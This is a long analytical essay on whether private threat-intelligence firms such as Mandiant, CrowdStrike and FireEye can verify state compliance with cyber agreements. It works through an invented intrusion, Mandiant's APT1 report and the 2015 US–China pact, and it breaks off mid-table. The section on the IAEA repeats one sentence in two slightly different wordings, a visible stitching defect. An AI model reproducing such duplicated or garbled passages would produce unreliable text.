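# Private threat-intelligence firms as verifiers of state compliance with cyber and AI agreements

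## How a private firm can come to judge whether a state keeps its word

Threat-intelligence firms collect data on computer intrusions, group the intrusions by likely author, and sell or publish the results. Mandiant (now part of Google), CrowdStrike and FireEye are among the best known. Their ordinary business is protecting corporate networks and cleaning up after break-ins, but many of the intruders they trace work for governments, so their reports sometimes bear on promises governments have made to each other. After the United States and China agreed in 2015 not to hack each other's companies for commercial gain, much of the public evidence about China's conduct came from American security companies. Such a company is a de facto verifier, meaning that people use its findings to judge compliance although no agreement gave it that job. Governments have begun to make promises about artificial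 intelligence too, and official inspectors are as scarce for those promises as for cyber agreements.

In UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, verification means gathering and analysing information in order to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. For a promise about hacking, that judgement depends on five questions:

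1. Did something happen?
2. Who did it?
3. Was a state responsible?
4. Did the act break the text of the agreement?
5. Who says so, and with what authority?

Security companies are best at establishing what happened and are often good at identifying who did it. They have less evidence about whether a state is responsible, and they can normally offer little more than an opinion on what the agreement's wording means or who has the authority to rule on it. A headline that a country "broke the pact" implies answers to all five questions, even when the company established only two.

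### An invented intrusion

Suppose two neighbouring states, Arden and Belmar, have promised in writing that neither government will hack the other's companies to steal trade secrets for its own companies. This kind of theft is called economic cyber espionage. Neither state has renounced spying for national security.

A year later, a program on an engineer's laptop at Tarn Turbines, an Arden manufacturer, starts copying design files to a rented server at three in the morning. Monitoring software that Tarn buys from a security company raises an alert. Within days, the security company's staff establish that intruders have been inside Tarn's systems for two months and have taken about 40 gigabytes of blade designs.

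The malware matches a program that the same company found earlier at a shipyard and a battery maker, and whoever set up the servers made the same odd choices each time. One group probably carried out all three break-ins. Its victims are in industries that Belmar wants to build, and its operators seem to work Belmar office hours. The analysts conclude, with moderate confidence, that the group works for Belmar's government, but they cannot see who pays it. The operators might be military officers, contractors on a government job, or the same contractors stealing on the side to sell to any buyer.

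The wording of the promise causes more trouble. Tarn also makes propellers for Arden's navy, and some of the stolen files concern those. If Belmar wanted the files for its own navy, the theft was ordinary espionage and did not break the promise. Calling it a breach would require knowing that Belmar's government meant the designs for a Belmar manufacturer, and the evidence for that is in Belmar. The threat-intelligence firm publishes a blog post anyway. Belmar's foreign ministry calls it a smear. Arden's ministers can endorse the post, quote it when convenient or ignore it, but no forum exists where Arden could prove the charge or Belmar could answer it.

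### What the firms can see, and what they miss

The alert at Tarn came from telemetry, the data that security software automatically sends back from customers' machines. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Statecraft and Strategy Under the Eroding Monopoly of Cyber Intelligence*, large security firms have access to hundreds of thousands of client computers. Analysts trust telemetry because they can check it themselves. Unit 42, the research arm of the American company Palo Alto Networks, gives its own telemetry the top grade for reliability unless there are signs that an intruder interfered with the logging. Telemetry covers only customers' machines, so a firm that sells mostly in North America and Europe will see much of what Chinese hackers do there, but far less of what anybody does to networks in China.

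Incident response, in which a victim calls in specialists after a break-in, gives the closest view. The responders can read logs, recover leftover tools and sometimes reconstruct the commands that an intruder typed. Those commands can help link one break-in to another. In Securelist's *‘Unpacking’ technical attribution and challenges for ensuring stability in cyberspace*, policy scholars and researchers from the Russian security company Kaspersky explain that some large hacking teams impose fixed procedures so that one operator can fill in for another, and the same sequence of steps then turns up at the next victim. But responders know only about the cases they are asked to fix, and their contracts may limit what they can publish.

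Firms also keep collections of malware. If a program found nowhere else appears in two break-ins, the same attacker is probably behind both. The same researchers acknowledge that this method is becoming less reliable. More attackers now use free, open-source tools, groups with the same sponsor share programs, and some groups steal tools from each other. Others plant false flags, evidence that makes an operation look like someone else's work. If analysts assign a tool to the wrong group, the error can mislead the whole industry for years.

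The remaining source is internet infrastructure records, which show who registered a domain name, which company rents out a server, and how its user configured it. Analysts can sometimes use these records to find a group's servers before the group uses them. A single internet address proves very little, though, because many customers may share it or rent it in turn. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, from the Japanese company Trend Micro, rates evidence with a letter for the reliability of the source (A to F) and a number for the credibility of the information (1 to 6). One internet address starts at D4, while a custom-built program for loading malware starts at the stronger rating of A2. Police with a court order could also trace the payments for servers. Private companies have no such power, which is one reason they so often fail to establish who employs the hackers.

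Google Threat Intelligence Group cautioned in its *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (July 2026) that no two organisations have exactly the same visibility, so the threat groups it tracks rarely match another firm's one for one. Two honest companies can therefore report different trends for the same country.

### From intrusions to named groups

Analysts usually start by looking for overlaps between intrusions rather than with a suspect. They group intrusions into an activity cluster when recurring tools, infrastructure and habits lead them to judge that the same actor was responsible. Collier and Ronis (2023), both then at Mandiant, wrote in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* that researchers rarely identify specific individuals or organisations. Most of the work is linking addresses, domains and similar traces, and any later claim about motive or sponsor depends on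 those links.

Unit 42 has published its rules for promoting clusters of activity to named groups. Two or more related events normally make a cluster, even if analysts don't know who is behind them. After watching the activity for at least six months, analysts can promote the cluster to a temporary group if they are confident that a single actor is responsible. A permanent name requires high confidence and evidence about the attacker, its tools, its infrastructure and its victims. A review board examines the case before each promotion. TrendAI's analysts must also construct the strongest rival explanation and rule it out. Most clusters are never promoted to named groups. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) reports 50 named groups at FireEye and thousands of clusters about which the firm had made no formal claim.

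Microsoft uses "Typhoon" in its names for threat groups that it links to China, and Google now uses "Castle" for China and "Relic" for Russia, so either company's label attributes a group to a country. TrendAI deliberately avoids national symbols, and its names indicate only a group's motive.

The practice of rating confidence in a judgement, usually as low, moderate or high, comes from the American intelligence agencies. The British security company Sophos, in its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, reserves "high" for judgements backed by sound argument and consistent, good-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps. The level describes how well a judgement is supported, so a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. Lee's *Structuring Cyber Threat Intelligence Assessments* describes intelligence as going one step beyond the evidence. For example, an analyst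 can establish as fact that malware is on a company's machine, but the conclusion that the attacker chose that company in particular is an assessment.

A diplomat reading a firm's attribution statement can easily miss two details. First, confidence depends on how specific the claim is. Collier and Ronis give the example of a team that is highly confident that the sponsor is the Russian state but much less sure which Russian group did the work. Second, public labels can hide differences in confidence. In Google Threat Intelligence's user guide *Suspected Attribution*, "Suspected" covers both high and moderate confidence.

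Attributing an intrusion can take months or years. In 2020, spies got into American agencies and companies through a tampered SolarWinds software update. Mandiant at first gave the intruders only a placeholder number, UNC2452, and merged them with APT29, a group it links to Russia, many months later. Unit 42 described a malware program called Bookworm in 2015 but didn't finish linking it to a known group, Stately Taurus, until 2025. Waiting is good practice for an analyst, but a placeholder number may well be useless to a government that has to decide this month whether the other side is cheating.

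### Technical, political and legal attribution

Attribution, or linking an operation to whoever carried it out, can be technical, political or legal. Technical attribution means linking the operation to a cluster of activity. Political attribution means naming a state, which a government can choose to do openly, privately or not at all. Legal attribution means holding the state responsible under international law.

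Security companies do the technical work of attribution, and many also name a country. *The Role of Private Sector Intelligence in a Divided World*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that such reports can work as political acts of a kind once reserved for governments. But a company's decision to name a country differs from a foreign ministry's, because a ministry has to consider retaliation, allies and its own secrets. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes a dilemma over evidence, in which publishing too little leaves others doubting that the right culprit has been named, while publishing too much reveals how the culprit was identified.

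Legal attribution requires still more. The articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 hold a state responsible for the acts of its own organs, and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Belmar is therefore responsible if the hackers at Tarn were its officers, but probably not if they were contractors working on the side for money. In the second case, it may still have neglected a non-binding 2015 norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Telemetry from a turbine maker will not show whether the hackers were officers or contractors.

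A compliance finding, meaning a judgement that a specific act broke a specific commitment, goes further than any of the three. It requires identifying who carried out the act, establishing which state is responsible and interpreting the text of the commitment. Governments have not agreed on how much proof an accusation requires. According to a Securelist article, Russia wants a legal duty to supply technical evidence, while China holds that accusers should offer "genuine, reliable and adequate proof" but does not call for making this compulsory.

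### Appointed verifiers and national technical means

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them, has powers and information that the companies lack. Its powers come from agreements with each state, based on the template in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state must accept checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, keep accounts of that material and let inspectors do their work, though it may object to particular inspectors. The inspectors' technical conclusion gives the amount of material unaccounted for in each area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy.

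The Agency's Board of Governors, which consists of member states, then decides what to do. It can act without proving that the state cheated if it finds, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, that the Agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion took place. Other disputes about the agreement can go to a panel of three arbitrators whose decisions bind both sides, but the panel cannot rule on the Board's findings on diversion. Fisher (2023) notes that it remains unsettled how severe a violation must be to count as non-compliance.

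A mandate does not guarantee access either. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported in November that Iran has kept the IAEA out of those sites since the strikes of June 2025. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats. But the mandate makes it possible to treat the refusal itself as a failing. In Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, calls access Iran's "legal obligation". No security company can claim that a state legally owes it access. However, the accused state cannot lock the company out, because the evidence comes from the victims' computers. I think this is the companies' main advantage over inspectors,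 and also why they so rarely learn what happened to the stolen files.

This is probably the companies' main advantage over inspectors, and it is also why they so rarely learn what became of the stolen files.

States can also use national technical means, such as their own satellites and signals intelligence, to monitor compliance. An agency that can intercept the hackers' messages may know exactly who gave the order, but it will often stay silent to avoid revealing how it knows. Arms control treaties that permit such means usually add "in accordance with international law", which UNIDIR explains is meant to rule out espionage. In cyberspace, much of the usefulness of national means comes from espionage. In *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015), Patricia Lewis of Chatham House warns that without shared verification, judgements about nuclear disarmament treaties would rest with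 a few national intelligence agencies. Cyber promises are already in roughly that position, and company reports are the main evidence that outsiders can read and partly check.

### Reliability, incentives and trust

Three tests apply to any private finding about a state's compliance, whether it concerns stolen blueprints or AI chips.

A company's finding is reliable if it gets the facts right, states a level of confidence that fits the evidence, and can be checked by others. The verification principles that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1988 call for timely, "clear and convincing evidence". A company may have clear and convincing evidence of an intrusion but far too little to show that a state breached an agreement.

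A verifier's motives affect who will believe it. Persbo (2010), in *The role of non-governmental organizations in the verification of international agreements*, recounts discussions with a dozen non-governmental monitors, among them Landmine Monitor, which tracks the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All thought they could usefully monitor states, but only half felt able to help assess compliance, and few would fully trust each other's assessments. Persbo attributes this more to motivation than to competence, since campaigners can be suspected of finding what they were looking for. Security companies have commercial motives instead. They win business by announcing discoveries first and keep it by protecting clients' secrets, so they can profit from either publishing or staying silent. A company's home country matters too. Derian-Toth and colleagues found that the US government and American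 companies make the most public attributions, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 75% of the state-sponsored operations in their data, which come from an English-language source. The 75% figure depends on whose hacking gets investigated as well as on how much each country hacks.

The last test is how a firm's report affects trust between the governments concerned. Verification is supposed to build trust, partly by letting a state show that it is behaving well. A company's report can help with this if it records a real fall in intrusions. It can also put public pressure on a government that wanted to handle an intrusion quietly. Mandiant, then part of FireEye, made the SolarWinds breach public. Contributors to the Council on Foreign Relations ask how long officials would have waited to announce it if the company had not, and whether the Biden administration would have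 responded in the same way.

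## Mandiant's 2013 report on a Chinese army unit

In January 2010, Mandiant wrote that the Chinese government might be authorising a wave of intrusions but that there was no way to determine the extent of its involvement. In *APT1*, published on 19 February 2013, the company named a unit of the Chinese army. The report is probably the clearest public example of a firm tracing individual break-ins to a named state body, because so much of the evidence for each step is in print. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", an industry term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for months or years. Mandiant was tracking more than 20 such groups with origins in China and considered the one it called APT1 the most prolific.

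### From 141 break-ins to one group

Mandiant attributed 141 break-ins to the group, the earliest in 2006. The victims came from 20 industries, and 115 were in the United States. In deciding that one group was behind all the break-ins, the analysts gave extra weight to matching custom-built backdoors (programs that let an intruder control a machine from outside), although one match was generally not enough by itself. Among the group's tools, Mandiant documented 42 families of backdoors that it believed were not publicly available. One kind fetched a web page and read commands hidden in the page's comments, which is why the group is also called the Comment Crew.

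Other researchers had come across the same intruders. According to Securosis' *Mandiant Verifies, but Don't Expect the Floodgates to Open*, the researcher Aviv Raff noticed that some of Mandiant's domain names also appeared in a post by the security firm Dell SecureWorks. In Dark Reading's *Chinese Military Tied To Major Cyberespionage Operation*, another researcher describes tracing malware at a university to the Comment Crew. The group's existence is therefore fairly secure, but its boundaries are less certain. Thinkst (2013), a security research company, pointed out that Mandiant admitted a single shared marker could not identify the group but never published how many markers were enough. Outsiders therefore could not repeat Mandiant's grouping.

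The intruders took blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results, pricing documents and executives' emails. In the 91 cases where Mandiant knew when the intruders' access ended, it had lasted 356 days on average. They took 6.5 terabytes from one victim in ten months. Mandiant's total of "hundreds of terabytes" is an estimate, because the intruders deleted their archives after copying them and the victims' systems had often overwritten the remaining traces before investigators arrived. The company also warned that its yearly count of victims might have risen only because it was seeing more of them.

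The biggest gap is that Mandiant had no direct evidence of who received the stolen files. It offered one suggestive case, in which the group repeatedly read the email of the chief executive of a company in a wholesale industry over two and a half years. During that time, news organisations reported that China had negotiated a double-digit price cut with the company on a major commodity. Mandiant conceded that the timing might be a coincidence.

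### From the group to Shanghai

APT1's operators rarely connected to a victim directly. They went through hop points, computers belonging to unwitting third parties, so that an attack could seem to come from almost any country. Between January 2011 and January 2013, Mandiant recorded the operators logging in to hop points 1,905 times through Remote Desktop, a Microsoft tool that shows a distant computer's screen. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were Chinese, and nearly all of those were in four blocks belonging to China Unicom's Shanghai network. Remote Desktop also transmits the user's keyboard setting, which in 97% of the logins was the layout for simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China.

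The records of HTRAN, a free program that relays traffic between computers, are even stronger evidence. An operator has to enter the address where HTRAN should send the victim's traffic, and would lose the connection if the address were fake. Mandiant saw operators enter an address 767 times, using 614 different ones, and 613 of those were in the same Shanghai address blocks.

A machine in Shanghai could itself have been a relay for somebody elsewhere. China's state news agency, Xinhua, raised a similar objection, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The security analyst Jeffrey Carr added that China had more free proxy servers than any other country and that some of them overlapped with Mandiant's address blocks. Mandiant answered that an impostor would have had to fake Chinese settings for years, in places where victims were not expected to look, without one slip. That seems persuasive,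 and hackers hiding behind proxies would have had little reason to use machines in only one city.

The operators also gave themselves away. China's censorship blocks Facebook and Twitter, so the easiest way for them to reach their accounts was from the hop points. Mandiant published three online identities:

- **UglyGorilla** asked a professor on a Chinese army website in January 2004 whether China had "cyber troops". That October the same persona registered the group's first known domain, and in 2007 signed a piece of malware. A leaked membership list from a hacking forum tied UglyGorilla's email address to one of the Shanghai blocks, and an account on another site gave the real name Wang Dong.
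- **DOTA** created dozens of email accounts for phishing and answered a verification text to a Shanghai mobile number within seconds. Mandiant read the password "2j3c1k" as shorthand for second bureau, third division, first section.
- **SuperHard** wrote malware and gave Pudong, a large district of Shanghai, as a location. Other Chinese groups used this person's tools too, and several people online shared the likely real name, Mei Qiang.

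The UglyGorilla trail is the best of these because evidence from several unrelated sites matches. The reading of DOTA's password is an ingenious guess, and Mandiant acknowledged that DOTA's trail did not lead clearly to a real person.

### From Shanghai to Unit 61398

The network data did not include the name of an army unit, so Mandiant turned to documents. Unit 61398 was the cover number for the Second Bureau of the Third Department of the army's General Staff, which handled signals intelligence, the interception of communications. In 2011 the Project 2049 Institute, an American think tank, had described the unit as apparently the department's main unit for targeting the United States and Canada. Mandiant found recruitment material asking for computing skills and English, and a China Telecom memo about providing the unit with fibre-optic lines in the name of national defence. It also located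 a 12-storey building at 208 Datong Road, in Pudong. It estimated from the floor area of 130,663 square feet that about 2,000 people worked there, which would be about 65 square feet each.

Mandiant then compared Unit 61398 with APT1. Both worked against English-speaking targets, needed the same skills, had large resources and had links to Pudong. Mandiant concluded that either APT1 was Unit 61398, or a secret organisation of mainland Chinese speakers had been running a huge espionage campaign "right outside of Unit 61398's gates".

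This step depends on there being no other explanation. Mandiant published no evidence tracing a particular login to the building. Two of the four address blocks had a registered contact in Pudong, but Thinkst noted that Pudong is the size of Los Angeles. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *State role in cyberespionage campaign?* called the link to the building "a lot of weird coincidence". Mandiant also argued that a government that monitors the internet so closely could hardly miss an operation this large. That is a good reason to think officials knew about the operation, but a weaker reason to think they ordered it.

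Critics named possible perpetrators that Mandiant's two options did not clearly cover. One commenter on Carr's blog suggested another Chinese agency, such as the civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. Thinkst asked how Mandiant had ruled out small, loosely connected non-government teams. China's legal responsibility would be the same whether the army or the ministry did the hacking, but might differ if freelancers did.

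### The critics and Mandiant's answers

Mandiant's wording became firmer between the summary and the conclusion. The summary calls APT1 "likely government-sponsored" and Unit 61398 "similar" to it, while the conclusion states that "PLA Unit 61398 is APT1". Neither passage gives a confidence level. Carr objected to this in *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws*. He wanted Mandiant to use the analysis of competing hypotheses, an intelligence method in which analysts list every plausible explanation and try to disprove each one. He also thought other states could run false-flag operations from a rented office in Pudong, though he did not doubt that China spied on a massive scale.

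Three Mandiant executives then spoke to Carr by telephone. In *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report*, Carr (2013) accepted that the company had tested some alternatives but still thought so serious a conclusion needed a more rigorous method. He also listed factual errors. Mandiant had called Hebei a borough of Shanghai, though it is a province hundreds of miles away, and had described an address 33 kilometres from the unit as "across the river". Carr also claimed that 208 Datong Road was the unit's pre-school. This correction looks mistaken, because Mandiant had listed a kindergarten separately among the unit's facilities, and American prosecutors later placed the unit's work near 208 Datong Road.

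Other readers accepted that the Chinese state was involved but disputed the scale. The Internet Governance Project (2013) thought 20 to 30 people could have run everything Mandiant documented, with the assent or on the orders of some part of the Chinese government. Ullrich (2013), in *APT1, Unit 61398 and are state sponsored attacks real*, called the report probably the best public summary of such attacks and considered its evidence conclusive.

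The publicity also raised suspicions, and some people called the report a marketing stunt, according to Softpedia's *Experts Criticize Report on Cyberattacks Launched by Chinese Military*. Mandiant did gain from it. Zetter, in *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China's PLA Hackers Came to Be*, recalls that few people outside the security field had heard of the company before, and FireEye later bought it. But Mandiant also released more than 3,000 indicators, such as domain names and malware fingerprints, knowing that the hackers would change their methods and become harder to follow. A commercial motive is a reason to check a finding carefully, and the indicators at least made some checking possible.

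Mandiant gave less help to readers who wanted the rest of its data. Thinkst put eight questions to the company, including how confident it was in the link to the unit and how much its definition of the group depended on Shanghai addresses. If analysts partly used those addresses to sort intrusions into APT1, finding that APT1 came from Shanghai would be less surprising. A year later, in the mailing-list exchange *Late Friday thoughts on the Kevin Mandia RSAC keynote*, Bejtlich (2014) defended the report on Mandiant's behalf, writing that the heads of the House and Senate intelligence committees, the National Security Agency and others had said the attribution was correct. Guido (2014) replied by asking whom secret evidence was supposed to convince. The officials may well have been right, but outsiders could not check their reasons, and Mandiant had stressed that its own conclusions used only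 unclassified information. In 2018 Bejtlich also denied that Mandiant had hacked back at anyone to produce the report.

### The indictment of May 2014

A better test of the report came on 19 May 2014, fifteen months after its publication, when American prosecutors announced 31 charges against five officers of Unit 61398. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) described them as the first charges against a state actor for this type of hacking.

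The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), matches Mandiant's account in several places. Its first defendant is Wang Dong, also known as Jack Wang and UglyGorilla. Eight of the ten domain names in one of its tables also appear in Mandiant's report. The registration details of five of the group's domains changed around 20 February 2013, the day after Mandiant published.

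Prosecutors had evidence that Mandiant had not published. The group's domains at one domain-management company typically went live when offices opened in Shanghai, went dead at lunchtime and at the close of business, and stayed off at weekends. This schedule more likely reflects salaried staff, though freelancers can also keep office hours.

The indictment also partly explains who benefited. Prosecutors alleged that a Chinese state-owned company hired the unit to build a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries, including American companies. The timing of the thefts also points to commercial interests. Sun Kailiang, another of the accused officers, allegedly took pipe designs from the nuclear company Westinghouse while it was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned customer. A third officer, Wen Xinyu, allegedly stole the past week's emails from six senior staff of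 the United Steelworkers union on the day in 2012 when it called for action against Chinese trade practices. Prosecutors described what the stolen files would have let a competitor do, but did not allege that any particular file reached a particular Chinese company.

Much of Mandiant's report remained unconfirmed. The indictment covers six victims, while Mandiant counted 141, and outsiders cannot match the two lists because Mandiant withheld most victims' names. Neither DOTA nor SuperHard is among the defendants. The two investigations also may not have been independent. Prosecutors do not mention Mandiant, but the South China Morning Post reported that tracks Wang had left online helped them, and that several security professionals had also been following those tracks.

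No trial followed, so no defence lawyer tested the evidence. The Justice Department noted in its announcement that an indictment is "merely an accusation". *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (Tandon, 2014) reported that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. The charges make it very likely that Mandiant identified the right unit, but they are much weaker support for the claim that this unit carried out all 141 break-ins.

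### Attribution without an agreement

Neither Mandiant nor the prosecutors made a compliance finding, because there was no commitment to measure China's conduct against until 2015, when the United States and China made their promise about commercial hacking. The prosecutors charged the five officers under American criminal law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* describes the case as part of an American effort to define an international norm against this kind of spying. Lemos's *Chinese Military Group Identified in Attacks on U.S. Networks* mentions a classified American estimate that reportedly also named Russia, France and Israel as active in cyber-espionage.

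Even if the 2015 promise had already been in force, Mandiant's report would not have established a breach. Like the propeller files in the invented Tarn case, much of what the group took from government bodies, aerospace companies and satellite operators could have been ordinary espionage. The steel database allegation comes closer to a breach because it involves a commercial customer, but it came from the FBI's investigation, not Mandiant's.

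## The first year of the 2015 US–China agreement: two firms, two verdicts

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a cyber agreement. No such commitment had existed when Mandiant accused Unit 61398. In October 2015 the American security company CrowdStrike reported new Chinese attempts to break into American companies, and journalists wrote that China had started cheating almost at once. In June 2016 FireEye, another American security company, which by then owned Mandiant, reported a steep fall in Chinese intrusions, and journalists wrote that China seemed to be keeping its word. The companies had measured different things, and neither had enough evidence to determine whether China was complying.

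### What the two governments promised

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) on Xi's visit, neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or industries an advantage over their competitors. Intellectual property included trade secrets and other confidential business data. To show a breach, an accuser has to prove that a government carried out the theft or knowingly supported it, that the thieves took intellectual property over a network, and that the purpose was to help companies compete.

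The agreement still permitted ordinary spying, even on companies. Menn (2015) pointed out in *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* that the two sides did not restrict spying for government secrets held by private contractors. They also did not specify whose companies they were protecting, so the promise, read literally, would cover Chinese theft from a Japanese or German manufacturer as well as an American one.

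Even the meaning of "government" was uncertain. Two days before the announcement, Xi had said that the Chinese government did not engage in the theft of commercial secrets "in any form". In his *Statement for the Record* (2015) to the House of Representatives, Mandiant's Bejtlich suggested that Xi might not count the army or the Ministry of State Security as part of the "Chinese government", which would reconcile his claim with the evidence against Unit 61398. In that case, the army would go on hacking American companies while Xi considered his promise kept. Bejtlich also pointed out that the United States itself spies on foreign companies, for example to uncover bribery. China could do the same without breaking the agreement, provided it did not pass the results to its own companies.

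The agreement contained no means of verification. The two governments set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue, which would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether a theft had broken the promise. Obama told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and kept open the option of sanctions, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*.

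On the same day, CrowdStrike offered to monitor China's compliance with software it sold. Dmitri Alperovitch, its co-founder and chief technology officer, wrote in *U.S. – China Agreement on Cyber Intrusions* that agreements were meaningless without follow-through and verification. He said the company's Falcon software, installed on customers' machines in finance, manufacturing, defence and other industries, would provide "unique visibility into whether China abides" by its commitment. Chief executive George Kurtz quoted Ronald Reagan's "trust, but verify" in *U.S. - China Cyber Agreement* (2015).

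### CrowdStrike's first three weeks

On 19 October 2015, Alperovitch published the first results. Falcon had detected and stopped intrusions at seven customers by hackers whom CrowdStrike linked to the Chinese government. Five of the customers were technology companies and two were pharmaceutical companies. The first intrusion came on 26 September, the day after the announcement. CrowdStrike had "a high degree of confidence" that several Chinese groups were responsible, including one it called Deep Panda, which many researchers blame for that year's theft of records from the health insurer Anthem. Alperovitch told Menn that the attribution rested partly on the servers and software the hackers used, including a program called Derusbi that had turned up in earlier attacks on Anthem and a defence contractor.

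The post gave outsiders little to check. CrowdStrike withheld the victims' names, citing client confidentiality, and did not explain its attribution in detail (Dilanian, 2015, *Cybersecurity firm: Chinese hacking on US companies persists*). It did publish what it said was a partial timeline of attempts against commercial companies that "fit squarely within the hacking prohibitions" of the agreement.

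Critics counted eleven attempts on that timeline, as did journalists such as Addady (2015). That is consistent with CrowdStrike's figure of seven, because CrowdStrike was counting companies and had said that many of the hackers kept trying to get back in after failing.

The main dispute was over the purpose of the attempts. CrowdStrike inferred from the victims' industries that the main benefit of breaking into such companies seemed "clearly aligned to facilitate theft of intellectual property and trade secrets". emptywheel's *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof of Ongoing* (2015), a post on an American national-security blog, disputes this inference. It argues that if CrowdStrike stopped the hackers before they took anything, there were no stolen files to trace, so showing a commercial purpose would require other proof, such as evidence that a company had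 ordered the hack. It also argues that spies hack technology companies for many reasons. China broke into Google to watch dissidents, and the United States broke into the Chinese equipment maker Huawei to find ways of putting back doors in its products.

Even the targeting of pharmaceutical companies is ambiguous evidence of economic espionage. A leaked American diplomatic cable from 2009 listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure, many of them connected with vaccines, and Chinese intelligence officers could see drug makers the same way. emptywheel acknowledged that economic espionage was quite possible. But proving it might mean waiting years for a Chinese copy of a drug to appear, and even then China could have obtained the formula without hacking.

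This criticism is mostly right, although it puts too much weight on how the thieves use the data. The two presidents made intent the test, so a theft could break the promise even if no Chinese company ever opened the files. That test helps an investigator who can read the hackers' orders, but not CrowdStrike, whose software records what happens on the victim's machine. It is also unclear whether the blocked attempts broke the agreement, because the governments had renounced theft without mentioning attempts.

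Alperovitch described the findings differently to different audiences. He told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that the news was that the Chinese had continued stealing trade secrets "even after making a pledge in the Rose Garden". According to Motherboard's *China Is Still Hacking US Companies After Promising It Would Stop* (2015), however, he could not tell whether the hackers were moonlighting or taking orders from the government. After the post had made national news, he added, "We are not stating anywhere that the Chinese are violating the agreement", a remark recorded by Carr (2015) in *How "Hat-tribution" on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*. This last statement fits his evidence, but the first version had already been widely reported, and Dilanian's report for the Associated Press opened by suggesting that China had begun violating the agreement almost immediately.

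Carr complained that the post mixed intelligence with a sales pitch for Falcon, and that no security company had ever explained how it distinguished government hackers from independent ones. CrowdStrike's obvious sales motive does not disprove the intrusions, and the company had given its findings to the White House. FireEye, a competitor, was more careful. Its spokesman told Menn that the state-sponsored Chinese groups it followed were still active, but that it was "premature" to call three weeks of activity economic espionage.

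Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, suggested to Motherboard that a better question was whether the pace had slowed. He wrote that diplomacy is "analog, not binary", so a partial reduction would still be progress. Alperovitch answered that the pace was more or less the same. Three weeks is a very short time to detect a trend, and Alperovitch had written in his post that some delay before China changed course was "not entirely unexpected", according to Dark Reading.

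### FireEye's three and a half years

FireEye could address Healey's question because it had records going back to early 2013. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 network compromises, which it defined as successful remote entry into a victim's network. The victims were American organisations in 182 cases and organisations in 25 other countries in the remaining 80. One victim was a privately owned Chinese conglomerate.

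FireEye found that the number of compromises active each month began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Segal (2016), in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, reads FireEye's chart as showing a drop from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, and thought Chinese officials might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. It concluded that the agreement was one point among changes that had been under way for years.

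Chinese intrusions continued, with 13 of the groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. An analyst compared that with the 60 to 70 groups FireEye had tracked in 2013, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The comparison probably exaggerates the fall, because a tracked group may be inactive. The monthly count of compromises is the better measure.

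FireEye described ten cases from this period. In one, three groups entered the networks of four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them. In another, hackers at an American high-tech company packed data about navigation software into compressed archives, a usual step before copying files out. In other cases, hackers installed back doors or collected passwords. FireEye did not report seeing business files leave the network in any of the ten cases. But one of the three groups in the semiconductor case had targeted a leading researcher's workstation in 2012, and Chinese groups had taken data from semiconductor companies as recently as July 2015, two months before the agreement.

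FireEye must have counted a long break-in again in every month it lasted, because at 60 a month, five months would exceed the chart's total of 262 break-ins. The line could therefore have fallen because victims were evicting intruders sooner as well as because fewer intruders were getting in. The last months on the chart are also likely to be too low. Mandiant's 2013 report found that intruders stayed for about a year on average, so in June 2016 some victims of that spring's break-ins probably did not know about them yet. This delay can exaggerate the end of the decline, but it can hardly explain a fall that began two years before FireEye published.

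FireEye drew its figures from Mandiant's investigations, the client networks it monitored, and data sent back by its products. It acknowledged that its view varied by region with its customer base, but maintained that the result was a reasonable picture of Chinese activity. It did not publish how many networks it was watching each month, so readers cannot turn the count into a rate. The real fall was steeper than the chart shows if the number of customers was growing, and shallower if the customers most attractive to Chinese hackers had left or bought better defences.

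### Both reports against the wording

The table sets each company's evidence beside the parts of the promise.

| Part of the promise | CrowdStrike, October 2015 | FireEye, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| A government conducts or knowingly supports it | High confidence in a link to the government; no knowledge of who gave orders | Strong signs of Chinese origin or interests; uneven and often unclear state direction |
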